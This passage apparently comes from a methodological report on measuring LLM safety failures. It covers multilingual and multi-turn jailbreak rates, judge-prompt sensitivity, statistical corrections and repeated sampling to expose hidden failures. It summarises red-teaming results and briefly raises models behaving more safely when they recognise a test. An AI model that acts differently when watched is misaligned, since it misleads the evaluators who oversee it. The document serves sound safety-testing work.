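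Zhang and colleagues also report that large values of $\tau$ cluster in physical crimes such as theft. This result depends heavily on the car prompt, which accounts for at least 7 of the 18 theft entries among the top 100. Without those seven, the average for theft falls from 4.0 to about 2.1, close to the average for discrimination.

They then repeated the test on a second collection, XSafety, which shares four of its ten languages with MultiJail. English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but eight more GPT configurations had joined the group and eight Grok configurations had left it. The reversal therefore occurs with more than one set of prompts, but a model's least safe language can change when testers use different prompts and compare different languages.

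### Reasoning turned on or off

Across the four randomness settings in the Stanford study, any one model's overall failure rate varied by at most about 2.5 points. Reasoning made a much larger difference in the Grok models. In English, the versions that answer directly failed on 35.4% of responses, compared with 10.0% for the versions that work through a problem first.

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, found a similar gap for one of these models, Grok 4.1 Fast. They work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need protection. They studied 15 commercial models, testing each with 2,006 single messages and an average of about 470 attempts within longer conversations.

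| Grok 4.1 Fast | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 34.15% | 23.98% | 10.17 |
| Longer conversation | 88.30% | 43.47% | 44.83 |

Reasoning reduced failures more in longer conversations than for single messages, in both percentage points and odds. Without it, the odds of failure were 1.6 times as high for single messages and almost ten times as high for conversations. Chance can't explain a 45-point gap, even though each conversation contained several attempts whose results are probably related. However, each later message in a conversation depends on the previous answers, so the two versions didn't receive identical prompts. Conley and Chang also relied on Cisco's existing labels without rechecking them.

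In Cisco's tests, Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate rose from 18.10% with single messages to 73.35% in longer conversations, while the rate for Amazon's Nova Lite fell by almost 35 percentage points. Cisco selected many of the prompts for their difficulty, so these figures are not estimates of how often the models fail in ordinary use.

Microsoft's *Grok 4.1 Fast Non-Reasoning* page supports the finding that this version is relatively weak, reporting that it was less safe than other models Microsoft evaluated and sells through the same service. However, a sibling model seemed less safe with reasoning. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), Grok 4.1 answered 7% of prohibited requests with reasoning and 5% without. On AgentHarm, a test of explicitly malicious tasks for agents, the figures were 14% with reasoning and 4% without.

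These results come from the developer, xAI, which tested Grok 4.1 with its standard system prompt. Conley and Chang tested Grok 4.1 Fast without that prompt. Any of these differences could explain the change in direction. A company can't assume from Cisco's figures that turning on reasoning will make another model safer, or even the same model with a different system prompt.

### Proposed causes

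The tests above compare finished models, which usually differ in training data, safety training and size at once. Comparing a model before and after a single change gives better evidence of what causes a failure.

*PsychoSafe* (2026) compares Qwen3.5-27B with a version trained to refuse in a psychologically informed way. The trained version almost never complied with harmful requests on one safety benchmark, but it refused only 17.0% of the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, while the original model refused 59.0%. In this model, safety training therefore improved safety on one set of prompts and reduced refusals on another. The researchers' explanation, that the model treated the XSTest prompts as outside the scope of its training, is a guess. A response that doesn't refuse also isn't always harmful.

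*Mood Matters* (2026) attributes refusal partly to grammar. Models refused 100% of harmful requests phrased as commands, the highest rate for any grammatical form, but they also refused 25% of harmless commands. For requests phrased as statements, the rates were 98% and 30%. When the researchers suppressed an internal feature connected with grammatical form, models complied with harmful requests in only 8% of cases, which suggests that the meaning of a request can be enough to sustain a refusal. Altering random features also induced refusals 18% of the time, so a small shift after such an intervention is weak evidence that the altered feature matters. The results support grammar as a contributing cause, but they don't explain why two models would respond differently to the same sentence.

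Models can have different weaknesses even when their safety training is the same. Chang and colleagues gave the same safety training to small models with separately trained bases, and the models were still weak on different combinations of template and request. Some differences between commercial models might also be due only to randomness in training.

Uneven language coverage plausibly explains why some GPT models failed most in Swahili or Javanese, but it can't fully explain the results, because Grok was safer in those languages than in English. The little public evidence suggests that xAI had not concentrated its safety work on other languages, since xAI disclosed that an error had limited the refusal tests in its earlier model cards to English prompts. Companies rarely publish how much of their safety training is in each language, and Zhang and colleagues say they have no explanation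 for the reversal.

Henselmans and Libert propose that Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 failed most often near the published wording of the insider trading scenario because they had trained on it. Both models' training data postdates the scenario, but nobody has shown that the data includes it. Claude Haiku 3 also failed most often near the published wording, although its training data should predate publication. Aithos suggests that the original wording is especially good at producing failures, even in models that never trained on it. That seems likely, since researchers usually publish a scenario because it produced failures. Training on the scenario could still have strengthened the effect in newer models, but testing this would require two versions of a model that differ only in whether they trained on it.

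A model might also recognize that it is being tested and behave more safely than usual. If only some models recognize a particular prompt as a test, this would produce a model-by-prompt interaction. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says that detecting and countering such awareness needs more research, and none of the comparisons of wording, language or settings described here measured it. In the insider trading experiment, a model that recognized the famous scenario and behaved more safely as a result should have failed less often on the published text, but Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 failed more often on it.

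## How can a real interaction be told from chance or from the judge's errors?

Testers who search a large table for its worst cell will usually find a bad one, even if no model has any special weakness. Suppose ten models each receive 50 prompts of ten types, and all 100 cells have a true failure rate of 2%. On average a cell will contain one failure. If the responses are independent, the chance that a particular cell contains four or more (an observed rate of at least 8%) is

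$$P(X \ge 4) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{50}{k}\,0.02^k\,0.98^{50-k} \approx 0.018$$

Across 100 cells, about 1.8 should look this bad by luck alone, and the chance of at least one is 83%.

The worst of the 100 cells will show a rate of 8.3% on average, four times its true rate. An observed rate is the true rate plus luck, and choosing the highest one favors cells with bad luck. The same bias occurs when some cells really are worse than others, so the worst cell in a published table probably has a lower true rate than the table shows.

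### Correction, pooling and fresh prompts

The simplest correction for running many tests divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of cells. With 100 cells, a result then counts only if chance alone would produce it less than 0.05% of the time, which here means at least six failures in 50 prompts. The chance of a false alarm anywhere in the table falls from 83% to under 5%. But a cell with a true rate of 10%, five times the normal rate, would reach six failures only 38% of the time. When it did, its observed rate would average 14%, so the correction does not remove the overestimate. Testers must also count every cell they looked at, including those in prompt groupings they tried and dropped.

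Partial pooling deals with the overestimate directly. It moves each cell's observed rate toward the average, by an amount that depends on how much of the variation looks like chance:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{average} + w\,(\text{observed} - \text{average}), \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true rates and $s$ is the standard deviation due to chance, which is about 2 points for 50 prompts at a rate of 2%. If the true rates vary by 1 point, $w$ is 0.2 and an observed 8% becomes an estimate of 3.2%. With 200 prompts per cell, $w$ would be 0.5 and the estimate 5%. A hierarchical model estimates $\tau$ from the table, so if the cells differ no more than expected by chance, all of their estimates end up close to the average.

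Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) argue in *HiBayES* that such a model needs no separate correction for multiple comparisons, because it estimates all the cells together. That works well when the true rates vary moderately around an average, but less well when there is a concentrated failure. If one cell in the table fails half the time, it alone raises $\tau$ to almost 5 points. The formula then puts that cell at about 42%, which is reasonable, but the larger $\tau$ also weakens the protection against false failures, so a cell that reached 8% by luck is still put at 7%.

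Testing the suspect cell again on fresh prompts avoids both problems, since testers choose the cell before they see the new results. If the cell's true failure rate is 2%, a second batch of 50 will contain four or more failures less than 2% of the time, and there is now only one test instead of 100. Rerunning the original prompts isn't enough, because the first batch may have included several requests that the model handles badly, and the model would probably fail on them again. Testers should also give the new prompts to the other models, in case the second batch is harder for every model.

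### How many prompts an interaction needs

Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many prompts as detecting a main effect of the same size. Consider two models and two prompt types, with $n$ prompts in each of the four cells and one response to each. Let $v$ be the variance of a single response. The main effect of the model is the difference between two averages over $2n$ responses each, so

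$$\text{Var}(\text{main effect}) = \frac{v}{2n} + \frac{v}{2n} = \frac{v}{n}$$

The interaction $p_{11} - p_{10} - p_{01} + p_{00}$ combines four separate rates, each with variance $v/n$:

$$\text{Var}(\text{interaction}) = \frac{4v}{n}$$

At a failure rate near 10%, $v$ is 0.09. With 100 prompts per cell, the standard error is 3 points for the main effect and 6 points for the interaction. Reducing the interaction's standard error to 3 points takes 400 prompts per cell. An interaction half the size of the main effect would need sixteen times as many prompts as the main effect to be estimated with the same relative precision. Giving both models the same prompts makes both estimates more precise if the models tend to fail on the same ones, but the improvement is equal, so the interaction still needs four times as many prompts to reach the same standard error.

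The gap in precision between a model's average and its individual cells grows with the number of prompt types. In a test with fifty prompt types, the average is based on fifty times as many responses as any one cell, so a test can measure averages very precisely and still have too few responses to measure a single cell well.

### A procedure in five steps

1. Send the same prompts to every model, with many different prompts of each type.
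2. Collect several responses to each prompt. With a single run, chance in the response looks like an effect of the prompt or its wording, which is why Romanou and colleagues treat their own figure for the effect of wording as an upper bound. (At temperature 0 the labels may hardly vary, as in the check by Zhou and colleagues, but users seldom run models that way.)
3. Fit a mixed-effects logistic model with and without a model-by-prompt term, and compare how well the two versions should predict new data.
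4. Convert the largest estimated interactions back to percentage points, look at their margins of error, and read the responses in those cells.
5. Test the few cells that still look suspicious on new prompts, alongside some ordinary cells for comparison.

The model in the third step can be written as

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{failure}) = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_t + (\alpha\beta)_{it} + u_j + v_{ij}$$

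where $i$ is the model, $t$ the prompt type and $j$ the single prompt. The first three terms are the average and the main effects, and $(\alpha\beta)_{it}$ is a model's special weakness on a whole type. The term $u_j$ is the difficulty that a prompt has for all models, and $v_{ij}$ is one model's own trouble with that prompt. The model treats the last three terms as draws from distributions whose spread it estimates, so it pools them. Leaving out $v_{ij}$ would be a serious mistake. Twenty failures on one prompt would then count as twenty separate pieces of evidence about the type.

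The conversion in the fourth step matters because the interaction term is in log-odds. In a textbook quoted in *Conditional Manatees*, Richard McElreath points out that variables in such models "will always interact to some degree", even without an interaction term. Vanhove (2019) also warns in *Interactions in logistic regression models* that interpreting an interaction is a separate problem from fitting one.

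### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute publishes HiBayES, a software package that can do much of this. It reads the logs of Inspect, the institute's framework for running tests, and fits Bayesian models to them. A Bayesian model starts with a prior, a stated range of plausible values for each quantity, and narrows it using the data. HiBayES estimates the result by drawing thousands of samples in several separate chains and checks whether the chains agree. According to its documentation, the package is still in development and users should expect bugs.

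An example configuration in HiBayES's *Getting Started* fits the same data twice, once with main effects for the model and the capability tested, and once with their interaction added. This is close to the comparison in the third step, except that the regression doesn't pool its estimates. According to HiBayES's *Statistical Models*, the built-in models that do pool have nested levels, such as groups and subgroups, and don't include a crossed model-by-prompt term. A team that wants pooled interactions would have to write its own model, which HiBayES allows.

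The difference between nested and crossed terms is easy to miss. When Luettgau and colleagues compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two coding tests and two reasoning tests, they nested each test within a subject and each subject within a model. This pulls a model's score on one coding test toward its score on the other. The approach suits comparing the models on each test, but the equation has no term for a test that is hard for both. That shared difficulty would appear as a separate dip in each model's results, and a reader could mistake it for two model-specific weaknesses.

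The choice of prior also needs care when failures are concentrated. In that comparison, the prior gives a 95% probability that the spread at each level is below 0.2 in log-odds, whereas a cell at 50% lies 3.9 above one at 2%. The tests had between 257 and 3,498 questions each, enough for large differences to show up despite the prior. With 50 prompts per cell, a tight prior could hide a severe failure. If the spread were fixed at 0.1, a cell with 25 failures in 50 prompts and an expected rate of 2% would get an estimate of about 2.5%. HiBayES lets the data increase the spread, so it would pull the estimate down less, but a team looking for rare and severe weaknesses should choose a wider prior and check it on simulated data that contain such a weakness.

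Luettgau and colleagues also offer a rule that two models differ if their 95% intervals don't overlap, and perform equally if one interval lies entirely inside the other. The rule for equal performance is unsafe for small cells. An interval from 1% to 30% contains one from 1% to 4%, but this shows only that the first cell has too little data. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), from the same institute, describe a better test in *Skewed Score*. The researcher decides beforehand which differences are too small to matter, and claims equivalence only if the whole interval for the difference lies within that range. A common choice is 0.18 in log-odds either way. An increase of that size would take a 2% failure rate to about 2.4%.

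The evalstats package is an alternative to HiBayES that uses conventional confidence intervals for small tests scored by model judges. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents the package, acknowledges that Bayesian methods have advantages in small studies and leaves a Bayesian version for future work.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

None of these methods will expose a judge that makes the same mistake on every batch of prompts. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, April 2026) shows how much the judge's instructions alone can change the results. (This is not the Zhang who led the study of ten languages.) Six models responded once to each of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged those responses under twelve versions of its instructions.

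All twelve versions defined harm as specific and actionable information for carrying out the request. In six, the judge had to assess each claim in the response separately, and in the other six it had to give one overall verdict. Three versions in each group gave the judge an expert persona. Each of the four combinations had three independent wordings.

| Model | Lowest harmful rate (%) | Highest harmful rate (%) |
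|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3 | 37.5 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9 | 26.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8 | 21.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9 | 17.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 | 5.2 |

The responses never changed, so all this variation comes from the judge. Because the models' rates changed by different amounts, the gap between DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 was 10 points under one wording and 32 under another. Changing from separate claims to an overall verdict raised DeepSeek V3's average rate from about 23% to 30% but lowered MiniMax M2's from about 2.8% to 0.4%, although the MiniMax change is only nine or ten responses.

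The pattern in the twelve results was too regular for chance to be the main explanation, even though chance tends to widen the range between the lowest and highest of twelve results, just as it makes the worst of 100 cells look bad. The third wording gave DeepSeek V3 its highest rate in all four combinations, and differences among the three wordings within a combination reached 20.1 points. Zhang suggests that describing the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist" made it stricter, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the third wording was also the strictest for DeepSeek V3 in the versions without a persona.

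Most of the disagreement concerned copyright. The harmful rate for the 100 copyright requests varied by 39.6 points between wordings, and by at most 5.4 points in each of the other six categories. The average over all six models varied by 12 points, and by a rough calculation, copyright could account for up to 10 of them. People can reasonably disagree about whether a close paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, and the result is less alarming for a team that mainly cares about weapons or cybercrime. Still, chemical and biological requests varied by 4.3 points around an average of only 5.5%.

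No person labeled the responses, so the study can't show which wording is most accurate. The judge was also one of the six models under test, and Zhang ran it only once on each response with each wording.

### Judges and items in AILuminate

Messing measured how much of the uncertainty in a safety score comes from the choice of judge. He gave 36 AILuminate prompts, three per hazard category, to Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek Chat v3.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Three of the 144 responses were missing, which left 141 prompt-response pairs. Three judges assessed every pair eight times under each combination of five instruction versions and three temperatures, producing 50,760 verdicts for about $12.

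In the latest version of the analysis, differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, items for 20.8%, the interaction of item and judge for 16.7%, and the interaction of judge and instructions for 12.4%. An earlier version from April gave the interaction of item and judge the largest share, 43.9%, but that was a share of the variance in single verdicts.

Averaging explains most of the change. With $I$ items and $M$ judges, the two sources contribute

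$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}\times\text{judge}}}{I\,M}$$

to the variance of the average. Disagreements about particular items largely cancel over 141 items, but a judge who is stricter in general stays stricter however many items there are. For judges to contribute 43.8% and the interaction 16.7%, the judges' general strictness needs only about one fiftieth of the interaction's variance in single verdicts. Someone using the overall score should therefore worry about strict and lenient judges. For someone examining one cell with a few dozen responses, disagreements about particular items matter much more.

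About 94% of the verdicts were "safe", and the judges were unanimous on most items. They disagreed on borderline cases, often about whether a refusal was adequate. In the April version, the interaction stayed among the two largest sources when Messing removed any one judge, so no single judge produced it. But three judges are a very small sample for estimating how much judges in general differ. If judges' strictness is normally distributed, the 95% interval for its variance runs from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times the estimate. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, funded the work.

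The decomposition doesn't show that any judge favored a particular model. Each item includes the response, so the interaction between item and judge combines the judge's trouble with certain prompts, with a certain model's style and with single responses. Messing acknowledges that his method doesn't isolate the interaction between model and judge.

### How a judge creates a false interaction

Judges make two kinds of error. Let $s$ be the share of real failures that a judge catches and $f$ the share of safe responses that it wrongly labels unsafe. If the true failure rate is $p$, the measured rate is

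$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Suppose two models both fail on 2% of fraud prompts and 2% of weapons prompts, and the judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly labels 1% of safe responses unsafe. The measured failure rate is then 2.8% for each model on each prompt type. If one model refuses fraud requests with a long explanation of how the fraud works, so that readers can recognize it, and the judge wrongly labels 10% of these safe responses unsafe, that model's measured rate on fraud rises to 11.6%. The results now show an interaction of 8.8 points, even though the two models are equally safe on both prompt types.

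If the model wrote this way about every subject and the judge had the same trouble each time, the model's measured failure rate would rise on every prompt type. This false main effect would make the model look less safe in general. False alarms produce an interaction when they depend on the combination of model and prompt type.

Missed failures can create an apparent interaction even if the judge catches the same share of a model's failures on every prompt type. Suppose both models fail on 2% of weapons prompts and 20% of fraud prompts, and the judge catches 90% of the first model's failures but only 50% of the second's, perhaps because the second's are harder to spot in long, polite answers. Ignoring false alarms, the measured failure rates are 1.8% and 18% for the first model, and 1% and 10% for the second. The measured rate is 16.2 points higher on fraud than on weapons for the first model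 but only 9 points higher for the second, which looks like an interaction of −7.2 points. In log-odds the interaction nearly disappears, because the odds rise about twelvefold for the first model and elevenfold for the second.

The AI Security Institute warns that judges can prefer outputs that are longer, have a particular style or contain certain keywords. Dubois and colleagues cite research in which judges also favored responses from their own underlying model. To measure these preferences, Dubois and colleagues add the judge to the statistical model as another factor. An interaction between judge and tested model can reveal favoritism, and one between judge and item can reveal disagreement about particular questions. Their examples all use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but don't show how large these biases are in practice.

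One of those examples shows why a single agreement score between judges isn't enough. The score for the simulated human and automated graders was below zero. Most of the disagreement arose because the humans consistently gave higher marks, and removing that difference raised the agreement substantially. Random grading errors could have produced the same low score, but the consequences for a suspect cell would have been quite different.

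### Checks that separate the sources

| Check | Chance in the tested model's responses | Inconsistent judge | Consistent bias in the judge | Real weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh prompts, same judge | Excess disappears | Excess usually disappears | Excess remains | Excess remains |
| Same judge, same responses again | Labels stay the same | Labels change | Labels stay the same | Labels stay the same |
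| Other judges, same responses | Failures confirmed | Labels differ in both directions | Excess shrinks, unless the judges share the bias | Failures confirmed |
| Human labels in the suspect cell | Failures confirmed | Some labels overturned | Many labels overturned in one direction | Failures confirmed |

No single check rules out both chance and judge error. Testing on fresh prompts rules out chance, but any bias in the judge carries over to the new results, so a cell can pass the fifth step of the procedure and still be a false interaction. Judging the same responses again takes little work, but a judge at temperature 0 may repeat its mistake. Zhang's results suggest that rewording the judge's instructions makes this check more demanding.

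Several judges help most if they come from different companies and assess the same stored responses, including some from ordinary cells. Messing estimates that using one judge instead of three would roughly double the variance of the AILuminate score. Averaging the three verdicts reduces the effect of one judge's quirks but hides disagreement in the suspect cell, so testers should look at each judge's rate there separately.

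Human labels are the most direct check on a bias that all the model judges share, but they have to come from the suspect cell. The human check of the Aymara matrix covered only about one response per cell, so it provides almost no evidence about whether the software was right about Command R and sexually explicit content. A person who checked 20 responses labeled unsafe in one cell and confirmed them all could say with 95% confidence that no more than 14% of the unsafe labels in that cell were false alarms. The person shouldn't know which model wrote a response, and should also check some responses labeled safe, since a biased judge may be missing failures.

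With enough labels from a cell, testers can estimate $s$ and $f$ for that cell and correct its measured rate:

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

For the example model that explains how frauds work, this gives (11.6 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 2%, the true rate. Using the judge's overall false alarm rate of 1% instead would give about 12% and leave the false interaction in place.

People also disagree with each other, so at least two should label each response. Of the two people who checked the seven-model corpus of Mishra and colleagues, one confirmed about 85% of the judge's harmful labels and the other about 58%. If the same proportions applied to a suspect cell with a measured failure rate of 12%, the rate would drop to about 10% by the first person's labels and 7% by the second's.

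## How can failures be found that an ordinary test run misses?

Retesting a cell helps only if testers already suspect it. An ordinary test run can miss a rare failure, for instance if the model fails on a prompt once in fifty runs and the testers ran it five times. It can also record many failures without testers seeing what they have in common, because nobody labeled the shared feature as a prompt type. Running the same prompts more times will expose rare failures, but to find an unlabeled type, testers need to search for groups of prompts that fail together.

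### What five clean runs prove

If a model fails on a prompt with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $N$ runs is

$$P(\text{no failure}) = (1-p)^N$$

A prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 90% chance of passing every run in a set of five, and about a 5% chance in a set of 150.

Testers usually need the reverse calculation, which gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after $N$ clean runs. Setting $(1-p)^N$ equal to 0.05 gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

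$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N} \quad \text{for large } N$$

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance that a prompt with a 2% rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 98% |
| 5 | 45% | 90% |
| 20 | 14% | 67% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

Five clean runs prove very little about a prompt, which could still fail 45% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% takes almost 3,000 clean runs, and the result applies only to the model, temperature and wording tested.

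Extra runs affect the average failure rate and the number of failing prompts differently. If prompt $i$ has failure rate $p_i$ and there are $M$ prompts, the expected values are

$$\text{average rate} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i, \qquad \text{prompts seen to fail} = \sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right]$$

$N$ doesn't appear in the first formula, so more runs make the average more precise without changing its expected value. The second can only grow with $N$, as the union does when more rewordings are added.

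### From 5 runs to 150

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) measured this growth on 5,694 prompts from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark built around risks named in government regulations and company policies. They tested two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, at a temperature of 0.2. Each model answered every prompt 5 times and then, in a separate run, another 150 times, for nearly 1.8 million responses. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, and a response counted as a failure if it contained harmful content or didn't adequately refuse a harmful task.

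| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, 5 runs | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failure rate, 150 runs | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts seen to fail, 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts seen to fail, 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |
| Hidden failures | 790 | 214 |

A hidden failure here is a prompt that never failed in the 5 runs but failed at least once in the 150. The average rates barely changed with the extra runs, as the formula predicts, but the number of prompts seen to fail doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. Five runs were enough to estimate the average, but a list of dangerous prompts based on them would have missed half of Qwen's and nearly three quarters of Gemma's.

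Running every prompt 150 times takes a lot of compute, so the researchers tried to predict which of the clean prompts would fail later.

1. Run each prompt five times and label the responses.
2. Describe each prompt with 1,059 numbers. Of these, 1,024 form an embedding, a list of numbers that software assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The other 35 measure features such as length, punctuation and readability.
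3. Divide the prompts into five groups, keeping prompts with the same intent together.
4. Train a predictor on four of the groups, using only the results of the five runs, and have it score the prompts in the fifth. Repeat until every prompt has a score. The predictor, XGBoost, combines 120 small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones.
5. Remove the prompts that have already failed, rank the rest by score and run the top tenth 150 times.

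The third step keeps similar prompts together so that the predictor can't score a prompt accurately just because it was trained on a near copy. Training did not use the results of the 150 runs.

In the top tenth for Qwen, 201 of 493 prompts (40.8%) had hidden failures, compared with 16.0% of all the clean prompts. This is 2.54 times the yield of a random choice (95% interval 2.30 to 2.81). In the top tenth for Gemma, 40 of 561 prompts (7.1%) had hidden failures, compared with 3.8% overall, which is 1.87 times the random yield (95% interval 1.34 to 2.36). These intervals don't include the uncertainty from training the predictor.

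These yields would save a tester a good deal of money. But about three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures and four fifths of Gemma's were outside the top tenth of scores, so a low score is no evidence that a prompt is safe.

A much simpler method, ranking the clean prompts by their average similarity to the five nearest prompts that had already failed, did almost as well. Its yield was 2.40 times that of random selection for Qwen and 1.68 times for Gemma. Broadwater and Broadwater didn't formally test the differences between methods, so there is little reason to prefer the more complicated one. A team without a statistician could look for prompts similar to known failures.

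The useful signals also differed between the models. Starting with the longest prompts found 1.64 times as many hidden failures as chance for Gemma, but only 0.82 times as many for Qwen. The study doesn't report whether the two models' hidden failures were on the same prompts, so we can't tell how many are interactions. To find out, testers would need to give the same selected prompts to several models, with the same number of runs for each.

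### Could the judge have produced the hidden failures?

A single false alarm in 150 runs is enough to mark a safe prompt as a hidden failure. If the judge wrongly labels one safe response in 1,000 as unsafe, independently each time, the share of perfectly safe prompts that it will mark is

$$1 - 0.999^{150} \approx 14\%$$

This is close to the 16.0% of Qwen's clean prompts that later failed, and far above Gemma's 3.8%. Gemma's figure means that evenly spread false alarms can't have exceeded about 0.26 per 1,000 of its responses, even if every one of its hidden failures was a false alarm.

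Broadwater and Broadwater acknowledge that judge errors affect both the training labels and the final results, but their human check can't show how these errors build up over 150 runs. One of them labeled 200 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with the judge on 80.0%. Of the responses the judge had called failures, the human also called 81.1% failures. If the other 19% is typical, about 1,000 of Gemma's roughly 5,400 failure labels were false. Spread evenly, these false labels would have marked about 16% of all prompts. They must instead have been concentrated on relatively few prompts, perhaps those whose responses were repeatedly labeled failures.

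Because the 5 runs and the 150 runs were separate, the published counts allow another check for false alarms. If false alarms were rare and evenly spread, the number of prompts that failed only in the 5 runs should be about one thirtieth of the number that failed only in the 150. For Gemma, the counts were 8 and 214, which is close to that ratio. Real failures that occur much less than once in 150 runs would produce the same ratio, so these counts don't show whether the failures were real.

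Qwen's results are more convincing. If all 790 of its hidden failures were evenly spread false alarms, about 24 prompts should have failed only in the 5 runs, but 7 did. By this estimate, such false alarms account for at most about a quarter of the 790, or half if the count of 7 was low by chance. Most of the rest must be prompts that the judge flagged repeatedly.

The ranking's success is also evidence against purely random errors, since no ranking could predict those. But the judge may make more mistakes on some subjects than on others, and the predictor learned from the same judge's labels, so it could have learned where the judge tends to err as well as where the model tends to fail.

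Testers could settle much of this by reading the flagged responses. For Gemma, reading one flagged response from each of the 214 prompts would take about as much reading as the human check already involved. Testers could also require two flagged responses before counting a prompt. At the maximum rate of 0.26 false alarms per 1,000, only about four of Gemma's 5,610 clean prompts would be flagged twice by mistake. However, this rule would also discard real failures that occurred only once.

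### Accelerated prompt stress testing

Engineers test electronic parts under heat, vibration or high voltage to bring out faults sooner than ordinary use would. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applies this idea to language models, with repetition and higher temperature settings as the stress. Broadwater selected about 90 AIR-Bench prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, and gave them to GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. Each model answered every prompt three times at temperature 0, as in an ordinary benchmark. It then answered each one 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8.

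In Broadwater's main comparison, Gemma and GPT-OSS scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1 with three runs, so they looked about equally safe. With 100 runs at the same temperature, their failure rates were 19.5% and 7.8%. Broadwater concludes that the small test missed a large difference in reliability.

But more runs at the same temperature shouldn't change an average by that much. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. The three-run score gives half credit to a response that neither refuses clearly nor provides harmful content, while the failure rate counts it as a full failure. The 100 runs can be rescored with the three-run method using their published label rates.

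| Share of responses, 100 runs | Gemma 3n E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 80.5% | 92.2% |
| Harmful | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| No clear refusal | 14.1% | 0.5% |
| Incoherent | 0% | 6.1% |
| Score with half credit | 0.876 | 0.924 |
| Score reported after three runs | 0.978 | 0.989 |

The remaining gaps of 10 and 6.5 points are too large to be due to chance in 270 responses per model, so something besides the number of runs must have differed between the two tests, perhaps the labeling. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, a shorter account of the project, reports three-run failure rates of roughly 7% or more for every model, but a score of 0.989 can't correspond to a failure rate above 2.2%. It also describes about 225 prompts instead of 90. The headline comparison is therefore poor evidence that repetition reveals a higher failure rate,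 and the later AIR-Bench study is evidence against that claim because its averages didn't change.

The stress test is more useful for other purposes. In the shorter account, 81.7% of model-prompt pairs had no failure in three runs, while the average failure rate across all pairs was 14.4%, so about 79% of responses in the remaining pairs failed. At temperature 0, most failures came from prompts that a model handled badly nearly every time, and three runs were enough to find those prompts.

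The ratio between the two models' failure rates also depended on what counted as a failure. Gemma failed 4.2 times as often as GPT-OSS when only harmful responses counted, 11.4 times as often when unclear refusals counted too, and 2.5 times as often when incoherent text was also counted. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.8 lowered GPT-OSS's failure rate from about 8% to 3%, while the other three models' rates stayed roughly the same.

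### Refusals that change from run to run

Larsen's *The Instability of Safety* (2026, first released in December 2025) examined how often a model changes its decision about the same request. Larsen gave 876 plainly worded harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for 70,080 responses in total. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the percentage of requests whose label changed at least once.

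| | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |

Gemma and Llama were almost equally stable at temperature 0, but at temperature 1.0 the label changed for nearly twice as many of Llama's requests as of Gemma's. A test at temperature 0 would have missed this difference.

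Across the four models, the label changed for 24.9% of requests on average, but some of these changes were not between safe and unsafe. With only two labels, the figure falls to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as unsafe and to 11.4% if it counts as a refusal. Many of the unstable requests involved copyright, which also produced most of the disagreement between versions of a judge's instructions. A closer analysis of Llama's responses sorted the requests by keywords. The most common label covered fewer than 16 of the 20 responses for 89% of copyright requests, 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

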